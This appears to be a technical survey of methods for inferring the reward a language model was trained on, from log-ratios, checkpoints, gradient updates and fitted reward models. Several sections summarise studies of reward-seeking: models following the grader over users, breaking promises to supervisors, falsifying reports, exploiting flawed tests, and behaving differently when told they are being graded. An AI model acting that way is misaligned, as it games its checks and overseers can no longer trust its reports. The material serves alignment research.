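Every correct answer in the table has a higher log-ratio than the wrong one, whatever the optimiser or stopping time, because the policy gradient always raises the logits of answers that earn 1 and lowers the logits of answers that earn 0. When each response has its own logit and the reward is 0 or 1, an investigator could tell which responses passed the verifier by sorting them by log-ratio into a high group and a low group. The investigator couldn't learn anything about the reward from the sizes of the gaps within or between the groups.

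The dividing line isn't at zero, as C's negative log-ratios show. In a real network, shared weights also blur the groups.

If the policy never sampled a response, however, the response's log-ratio does not depend on the reward it would have earned. Suppose the example had a fourth answer, D, with a starting probability of one in a million. In 100,000 samples for this prompt, there is about a 90% chance that D never appears. Training then leaves its logit unchanged, whether D would have earned 0, 1 or 100. By the time the policy gradient has reduced A to 1%, D's log-ratio is −1.29, because the other logits have changed. That puts D between C at −0.93 and A at −4.09, so D appears to have earned a middling reward even though the verifier never scored it.

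In a real network, training can also change behaviour on subjects that no reward covered. The first 83% of Beam's training run included no search or browsing tasks. Yet its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 at 27% of the run to 57.9 at 83%. Log-ratios on browsing tasks over that period would reflect real changes in behaviour that no browsing reward caused.

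An investigator who has the verifier can avoid inversion and measure how often each model passes on a given prompt, which reliably estimates how training changed the success rate. The investigator could still misidentify the reward if the developers used a hidden second check. In Beam's software tasks, for example, a submission could pass every test and still earn nothing because the judge classed it as cheating.

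### Reasoning text that the reward leaves open

A reasoning model writes a long reasoning text and then an answer, and the usual verifier scores only the answer. Every text that leads to the correct answer earns the same reward, whether it is a careful derivation, a vague plan or a justification for an answer the model had already chosen. These texts are tied, like B and C, so without a reference penalty any mixture of them is optimal.

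Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to the reasoning text in practice in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. For their first measure, causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer immediately. If the probability of its final answer is already about the same as with the full text, the rest of the reasoning had little effect. The score averages the difference between the two probabilities over all the cut-off points, so a score near zero means the model had effectively decided on its answer before it began to reason.

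The second measure, sufficiency, is whether someone else could get the answer from the text. The researchers remove any explicit statement of the answer and give the text to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers agree. The test is lenient because a text can pass without containing every step.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles and problems. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

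The researchers also trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, accuracy was about as good as with reasoning, or better. On a matrix-manipulation task, the reasoning shrank to high-level or incomplete plans, even though accuracy can improve on such tasks. But on geometry problems, it contained concrete calculations that another model could check.

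A further run added rewards for causal importance and sufficiency to the reward for correct answers. It matched the accuracy of ordinary training, but its reasoning scored higher on both measures. This is the best evidence that the reward for correct answers does not determine the reasoning text. A small amount of SFT on good reasoning before reinforcement learning also raised both scores. The starting model mattered even without these changes, since the initial and final scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

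Most of a response's log-ratio may come from text that the verifier did not check. If the starting model is right 40% of the time, training can raise the log-probability of answering correctly by at most 0.92 nats, but a drift of 0.01 nats per token over a 2,000-token solution adds 20 nats. Inverting the log-ratios of whole responses could therefore suggest a strong preference for a particular style of reasoning when the developers had none.

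### How unrewarded traits spread

If a trait is common among the responses that earn reward, training can spread it even though the reward doesn't mention it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s(y) be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise, and let ω(y) be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω under the old policy is 1, so

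change in the trait's frequency = average of ω·s − average of s = covariance of ω and s

This equation holds exactly for any update. Log ω is the log-ratio between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the equation uses the same measurements as inversion without treating them as rewards. For a small mirror step on one prompt, ω is about 1 + η·(r − mean reward), so the change is about η times the covariance between the reward and the trait.

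Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a trait they call sycophancy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. The researchers repeated every condition three times.

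The test for the trait used 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. It compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint named that answer and when the hint named a different wrong answer. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The sum of the covariances from the individual updates closely predicted the measured change.

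The reward was for correct arithmetic throughout training. Following a hint that is right half the time gives an average reward of 0.5, twice as much as guessing among four options, so a weak model could gain reward without learning to calculate. On a question with a wrong hint, the log-ratio would then favour the hinted answer, which the verifier would score 0.

### Whether a model follows the grader

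The hint experiment separates the reward used in training from the rule that the model learned. The same distinction matters for a model's apparent aims. A model that tries to do what its user wants and a model that tries to satisfy whatever grades it may give identical responses on every training prompt, in which case their log-ratios would also be identical. Redwood Research's behavioural selection model predicts which motivations emerge based on how strongly training selects the behaviour they lead to and how likely they were initially. Here a "motivation" is only a way to describe and predict a model's decisions, and need not correspond to any particular mechanism inside the network.

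In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed about their grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents have to give users the opposite preference because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

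As a check, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other coding tests, it mostly did again, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weaker training of that version and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

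They then applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 copies, one for each combination of three coding styles, two directions and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. Preferences in the other three pairings changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and on a test about broken promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

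The promise test also allowed a comparison of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

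| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The two late copies had been through the same reinforcement learning and differed only in the documents they were given afterwards. An investigator who inverted both against the same reference would still find the log-ratio for breaking the promise over keeping it 4.2 higher in one than in the other. No single reward for honesty or for finishing tasks describes what the run instilled, because the late checkpoint's choice depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

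A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the change and found that none adequately accounted for it. For example, if later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better, the effect should also have increased in pairings without the grader. The results come from particular coding and honesty tests on intermediate checkpoints, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves.

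Training that rewards cheating strengthened the same tendency. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flawed tests shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred way of building lists, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points with this training and 2 in the original model.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment at Anthropic, in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model often cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve grading. It also began to misbehave on those tests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. An investigator who compared log-ratios only on ordinary conversations might miss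 what the model had learned from this training.

### Predicting which traits will spread

Measuring a finished model doesn't explain why a tendency to follow the grader would grow. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

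*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study one possible pressure towards reward-seeking, the variety of the training tasks. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because trying to work out what the grader scores highly can earn reward in many environments, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle earns it only on that puzzle. The less likely the starting model is to reason about reward, the more varied the training has to be before such reasoning dominates. The boundary between training where it dominates and training where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The toy model doesn't show how varied real training would have to be, but it suggests that two developers who use the same verifier on the same maths problems could instil different aims if one of them also trains on many other kinds of task.

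## Recovering a reward from checkpoints or fitted reward models

Many rewards can explain a finished policy, especially one trained without a penalty. The updates that produced the policy narrow the choice, because each one shows which responses training was making more likely. Some methods infer a reward from successive checkpoints, which need not be optimal. Others return every reward consistent with an imperfect policy, and still others fit a separate reward model to the policy's responses.

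### Two successive policies

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) considers an observer who watches another agent learn a task and wants to infer that agent's reward. The learner gets a bonus, weighted by β, for keeping its choices random. This bonus acts like a KL penalty towards a reference that gives all actions equal probability.

The learner improves by soft policy improvement. It first works out Q_1(s,a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, π_1. Its next policy is

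π_2(a|s) ∝ exp( Q_1(s,a)/β )

Taking logarithms shows that β·log π_2 equals Q_1 minus a quantity that depends only on s. Q_1 also obeys a recursion, because the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Substituting β·log π_2 for Q_1 in that recursion gives a reward in terms of the two policies:

r̄(s,a) = β·log π_2(a|s) + β·γ·E[ KL( π_1(·|s′) ‖ π_2(·|s′) ) ]

The result differs from the true reward by a shaping term, f(s) − γ·E[f(s′)], where E averages over the next situation, s′, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The shaping term doesn't change the optimal policy. Neither π_1 nor π_2 has to be optimal.

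For a language model, the next situation is just the text with one more token. If we replace the randomness bonus with a KL penalty, set γ to 1 and add up the tokens, the same proof gives

r(y) = β·log( π_2(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β·(sum of KL(π_1‖π_2) over every position after the first) + a constant for each prompt

The first term is the extracted reward, and the second corrects for unfinished training. Suppose the reference model begins half its solutions with "Factor" and half with "Guess", which lead to a correct answer 50% and 10% of the time, respectively. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, β is 0.5, and the trained model is one exact soft improvement from the reference.

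| | "Factor", correct | "Guess", correct | "Factor", wrong | "Guess", wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Extracted reward | 0.44 | 0.51 | −0.56 | −0.49 |
| Correction | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.34 | −0.34 |

The extracted reward wrongly favours solutions that begin with "Guess". The improvement chose the first word based on how well the old policy would finish the solution, and the old policy finished "Factor" solutions worse than the new policy does. The correction accounts for that difference and restores a gap of exactly 1.

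The correction doesn't help with errors that arise when a whole response counts as one action. In that case, there are no later positions, so the formula becomes the ordinary inversion. If the ordinary policy gradient has ranked two answers wrongly, this method ranks them wrongly too.

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula on a small grid where the policies were known exactly. The learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72. A new agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the best possible score.

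They then gave the observer only 1,000 sampled moves after each update, and tried learners that followed other rules. The observer still assumed soft policy improvement, with a β of 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. It fitted a single reward to all the updates, with a separate shaping term for each.

| Learning rule | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Score with recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
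| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The last experiments used four simulated robots that learned with PPO. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, agents trained on the recovered reward reached 1.54, 1.53 and 1.40 on three of them. On the fourth, a one-legged robot called Hopper, the score was −0.99. Hopper falls over often in early training, and the researchers suggest that the observer wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was a goal, though they didn't test this.

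These scores measure the new agent's performance, not how closely the recovered reward matches the true one. In the robot experiments, the reward network and the new agent both started from a copy of the learner's latest behaviour, so some of the performance came from imitation, though imitation alone would probably not raise scores well above 1.

### Successive weight updates

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the learner follows the ordinary policy gradient. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights ω. The gradient is then a weighted sum as well. If column j of a matrix G_t holds the gradient that feature j alone would produce at step t, the network's parameters θ change by

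θ_{t+1} − θ_t = η_t·G_t·ω

where η_t is the learning rate. The method, LOGEL, chooses the ω that minimises

Σ_t ‖ θ_{t+1} − θ_t − η_t·G_t·ω ‖²

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

ω = ( Σ_t η_t²·G_tᵀG_t )⁻¹ · Σ_t η_t·G_tᵀ(θ_{t+1} − θ_t)

The inverse exists if the features push the parameters in sufficiently different directions.

This approach corrects the ranking error of the ordinary policy gradient. In the example with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 for A, B and C, the first step changed the logits by −0.204, 0.138 and 0.066, which wrongly ranked B above C. These changes were scaled by the starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so dividing by those probabilities gives −0.34, 0.46 and 0.66. B and C then exceed A by 0.8 and 1, the same differences as in the rewards.

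The method can even recover a reward whose optimum the model can't express, because it fits the reward to the direction of each step rather than to the end point. In the example with responses D, E and F, the model has only one parameter, so the reward extracted from any policy it can express is wrong. Two exact gradient steps taken from different values of that parameter would still determine both reward gaps.

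Unlike inversion, the fit can also show that the assumed account of the training is wrong. A network has far more parameters than the reward has features, so a wrong account will usually leave large residuals. But if the learning rates are unknown, LOGEL has to estimate them along with ω. Doubling ω and halving every learning rate gives the same fit, so the scale of the reward again can't be recovered.

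In practice, the observer must estimate G_t from sampled behaviour. Ramponi and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples per policy. Observing more learning steps removes only part of this error, because noise in the estimated gradients also biases the recovered reward.

The bias had little effect in their grid experiment, where five regions had reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The observer recovered the weights from a single learning step when it had enough samples, but needed several steps when each had only five short trajectories. LOGEL also recovered the weights from learners that used Q-learning and two soft methods. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the policy-gradient learner.

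LOGEL also found a useful reward for Hopper from ten PPO updates. However, it only had to weight two features, the distance moved and the size of the action, whereas the competing method had to fit a neural network. Much of LOGEL's advantage may have come from being given the features that made up the reward.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, 2024) replace the list of features with a neural network. They assume plain stochastic gradient steps with a small, known learning rate, and estimate each policy from the agent's behaviour. One episode contains too little data for this, so they pool several consecutive ones. Pooling more episodes shrinks one part of their error bound but increases others, because the policy changes between episodes.

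### What changes with Adam, batches and clipping

Developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. On the first step, nearly every weight moves by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. A least-squares fit that treats this movement as a gradient would give misleading reward weights.

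An investigator with the optimiser's saved state can undo this. With the usual settings, the new running average m is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current gradient, so

gradient = 10·m_new − 9·m_old

This requires the state from two consecutive steps, which published weights don't include. Gradient clipping shrinks a gradient that is too large by multiplying the whole gradient by one factor, so it affects only the scale of that step.

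Batches add noise, because each real step uses a limited number of sampled responses instead of the average over all possible ones. If the developers logged the batch, the noise becomes useful. For the first update on a batch, the reward part of the gradient is

Σ_i A_i·∇log π(y_i)

apart from a constant factor, where A_i is the advantage of response i. The investigator can calculate every ∇log π(y_i), which leaves only the advantages unknown. A few hundred unknowns and billions of weights allow an exact solution as long as no response's gradient is a combination of the others. No list of reward features is needed. With GRPO, the solution gives normalised advantages, so the relative gaps within each prompt are right but their original scale is gone.

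Later updates on the same batch are harder to invert because clipping the probability ratios removes the reward term for some tokens. To work out which tokens to leave out, the investigator also needs the clipping limit and the policy that generated the batch. A KL penalty adds its own gradient, but this doesn't depend on the reward, so anyone with the reference model and the code can calculate and subtract it.

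Widely spaced checkpoints are a more serious obstacle. If 100 updates separate two checkpoints, the weight change is the sum of 100 steps, each with a different G_t. Treating that sum as one large step is accurate only if the policy hardly changed between the checkpoints. Neither Jacq and colleagues nor Ramponi and colleagues tested their methods on language models.

### Sets of possible rewards

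A third approach assumes only a bound on how far each observed policy is from optimal, without modeling the training. A policy's shortfall under a given reward is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve minus the expected reward this policy achieves. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which each observed policy's shortfall stays within the bound.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) apply this to several imperfect policies at once in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, and keep only the rewards feasible for all of them. As they explain, Poiani and colleagues (2024) showed that imperfect policies shrink the set of feasible rewards, but also required data from an optimal policy.

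The trained policy in the example gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.169, 0.623 and 0.208. Under the true rewards of 0, 1 and 1, its shortfall is 0.169. If the investigator knows that the shortfall is at most 0.169, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1 with the best answer earning 1, the true rewards are feasible, but C's reward could also be as low as 0.19. Adding a second policy, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and a shortfall of at most 0.2, raises the minimum feasible reward for C to 0.67.

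A reward of 1 for every answer also remains feasible. It makes every policy optimal, so no amount of data can exclude it. The feasible set is therefore never empty, and a bound that is too strict can exclude the true reward without any warning.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which require that the bounds don't exclude the true reward. Under the first, the set approaches the correct one if some mixture of the observed policies is close to optimal and the bounds are small. The second requires that, for every badly wrong reward, at least one observed policy would exceed its bound under that reward. This doesn't require a near-optimal policy, since many poor policies can together meet the condition if each is good at something different.

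From the set, the method selects the reward with the largest gap between the average observed policy and a worse baseline, such as the pretrained model. In the example, using only the first policy and taking the reference model as the baseline gives the correct rewards of 0, 1 and 1. But the rule favours extreme values. If the true rewards had been 0, 0.8 and 1 and the bound had been exact, it would still have returned 0, 1 and 1.

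The method was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The true optimal policy should have no shortfall under the recovered reward. Its shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method, which assumes that demonstrators choose better actions more often, reduced the shortfall only from 0.564 to 0.550.

A language-model experiment used five artificial demonstrators, each able to use one of five arithmetic tools correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reward model, had to score a perfect response above one with a small error. It succeeded 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. This shows that a language model can learn a useful reward from poor examples, but the experiment didn't test whether a trained model's reward can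 be recovered.

A natural extension would be to use checkpoints as the imperfect policies, but this requires a bound on how far each checkpoint falls short of the best possible reward. An investigator who could measure that shortfall would already know the reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them gradually, but they regard better ways of choosing them as an open problem.

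### Reward models fitted to responses

In three studies, researchers trained language models on a known reward and then inferred a reward from the trained models. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) and *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) studied training to reduce toxic language, while *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of rewards. All three fitted a reward model that scores responses from after reinforcement learning higher than those from before it.

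| | Joselowitz and colleagues | Patel and colleagues | Beigi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models studied | Pythia 70M and 410M | SmolLM2 135M and 360M, Gemma 3 270M, Pythia 410M | Llama 2 7B |
| Known reward | A toxicity classifier | A toxicity classifier | Five reward models, one per run |
| Main agreement figure | 84% and 89% accuracy at detecting toxicity | F1 score of up to 0.80 (Pythia 410M) | Rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known reward |
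| Reinforcement learning stages | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The F1 score combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1.)

Fitting a reward model in this way still assumes that training converged. In each pair, the trained model's response is labeled as preferred to the reference's, much as Olmo 3 Think's DPO pairs labeled one Qwen model's responses as preferred to another's. By the same argument, a flexible reward model fitted by logistic regression converges to log(π/π_ref), which is the extracted reward without the factor β, plus a constant for each prompt. IR³ uses four reference responses for each trained one, but its best fit is the same. The fitted reward therefore includes everything in the log-ratio, such as the effects of stopping early or of a second training stage. The checks for a wrong reference, length and sharpening apply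 here too.

These methods work when only samples from the two models are available, whereas inversion needs the models' probabilities. The fitted reward model can also score new responses without running either language model, and its scores may depend less on exact wording than a log-ratio does.

Joselowitz and colleagues instead froze the language model and trained a linear layer on its internal representation of each response. Each training pair had a non-toxic output from the trained model and a toxic one from the earlier model. The loss, as they write it, keeps falling as the gap between the two outputs' scores grows, so it doesn't fix the scale of the reward. Over 60 rounds of fitting, they obtained eight reward models with similarly good classification scores but different reward sizes.

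Patel and colleagues' failure-aware method adds a second component, trained only on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The method requires a larger score gap on those pairs or penalises errors on them more heavily. They prove that this shrinks the set of possible rewards, which, as with feasible sets, helps only if the true reward is still in the set.

The method treats the later model's response as better in every pair, which is often false after light training. In the example with answers A, B and C, five mirror steps of size 0.1 leave the policy close to the reference, so the later model's response is the worse one in 38% of pairs with unequal rewards. Logistic regression allows for such reversals, but a rule that gives extra weight to apparent failures also gives it to these wrong labels. In the experiments, the failure-aware method lost its advantage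 when few pairs contrasted a toxic response with a non-toxic one.

IR³ provides the strongest evidence that a reward model can recover a known reward. Its 98-million-parameter reward network, trained on 50,000 prompts, agreed with the known reward on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. The paper's introduction reports a lowest rank correlation of 0.89, but its results table lists 0.81 for one of the five rewards. With 5,000 prompts, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79. The training runs used PPO with ordinary settings, so useful information about the ranking can survive practical training, at least after a single stage with a known starting model.

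Beigi and colleagues also split the recovered reward into features that people can label. Using a small set of responses known to exploit the reward, they found 22 features linked to excessive length, including needless caveats and repetition. This method can reveal several influences on one reward, but the investigator must already have examples of the fault.

### Whether good classification means the reward was recovered

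Suppose four responses have true rewards of 1, 2, 9 and 10, and a method returns 2, 1, 10 and 9. A threshold of 5 separates the good responses from the bad ones, and the ordinary correlation is 0.97, but the method has reversed the order within each group. Classification tests only the boundary between the groups, so it misses this error. A policy trained on the recovered reward would favour the response with a true reward of 9 over the one with a true reward of 10.

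Patel and colleagues' results show the same problem in practice. They measured the distance between recovered and true rewards with STARC, which ignores differences in shift and scale. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores are about 1.4 apart. These are the results for Pythia 410M.

| Method | F1 score | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
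| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, failures found from small gaps | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier is further from the true reward than either standard method. The paper's text says that this classifier has the lowest distance, but its table contradicts that. The version that used toxicity labels to find failures is closest to the true reward, though its F1 score is no better than standard maximum entropy's.

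A reward model can also classify well because the researchers chose pairs that differ in the property they later test. In Joselowitz and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning lowered the 410M model's rate of toxic outputs only from 23.7% to 22.2%, but the reward recovered from it identified toxicity with 89% accuracy. That accuracy is high for such a small change in behaviour, so the choice of pairs probably contributed. But when a badly run training stage had left the 70M model almost unchanged, the fitted reward was no better than chance.

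The headline accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one class. In the appendix, the reward recovered from the 70M model correctly classified 99.2% of non-toxic test sentences but only 50% of toxic ones. That is an accuracy of about 75% on a balanced test set, well below the 84% in the main text.

Training a new model on the recovered reward is a more demanding test. Patel and colleagues reduced toxicity to about 6% using the reward their method recovered, compared with 9% using a standard method's reward and 4% using the true reward. Beigi and colleagues' retrained model won 48.1% of comparisons against the original trained model, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untrained starting model won 18.2%.

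Even so, retraining removed only about half of the difference between the starting model and the original, reducing the KL divergence from the original from 0.0458 to 0.024. (These values must be per-token averages, because a total KL of 0.0458 nats could change a win rate by at most 15 percentage points.) A DPO model trained on the same contrast came closer, at 0.018, without producing a separate reward model.

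Retraining shows that a reward leads to similar behaviour from the same starting point, but several different rewards could do that. A stricter test would compare the recovered and known rewards on new prompts, using pairs of responses to the same prompt that the classifier puts in the same group. It would also apply the method to a model trained on an unrelated reward, to see how much of the apparent agreement comes from the choice of pairs. The test would include several training stages, since each of these studies had only one stage of reinforcement learning and had the exact model from before that stage.

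### Comparison of the methods

The table compares each method with the six assumptions behind the inversion formula: training reached the optimum, the penalty was the exact reverse KL, β is known, the true reference is available and stayed fixed, one reward produced the whole change, and the model can express the optimum.

| Method | Assumptions removed | Assumptions kept or added | Access needed |
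|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion formula | None | All six | Probabilities from the policy and the reference |
| Learning from a Learner (Jacq and colleagues) | Training reached the optimum | Exact soft improvements, one reward and a known β; for a KL penalty, also the true reference | Probabilities from two successive policies, or samples from several |
| LOGEL (Ramponi and colleagues) | Optimum reached; model can express it; KL penalty with known β and reference | Plain gradient steps, one reward, known reward features | Successive weights, learning rates and samples; samples alone give a rougher estimate |
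| Neural-network version (Sivakumar and colleagues) | The same as LOGEL, and also the known features | Plain gradient steps, one reward, a small known learning rate | Samples from throughout training |
| Feasible reward sets (Kim and colleagues) | Optimum reached; any particular penalty, β or reference | One reward, correct bounds on each policy's shortfall | Samples from one or more policies, and a baseline to select a single reward |
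| Maximum-margin and failure-aware fits (Joselowitz and colleagues; Patel and colleagues) | Exact penalty and known β, if only the ranking matters | Later responses are better, the earlier model is the right comparison, one reward | Samples from both models |
| IR³ (Beigi and colleagues) | Known β, if only the ranking matters | The other five | Samples from both models |
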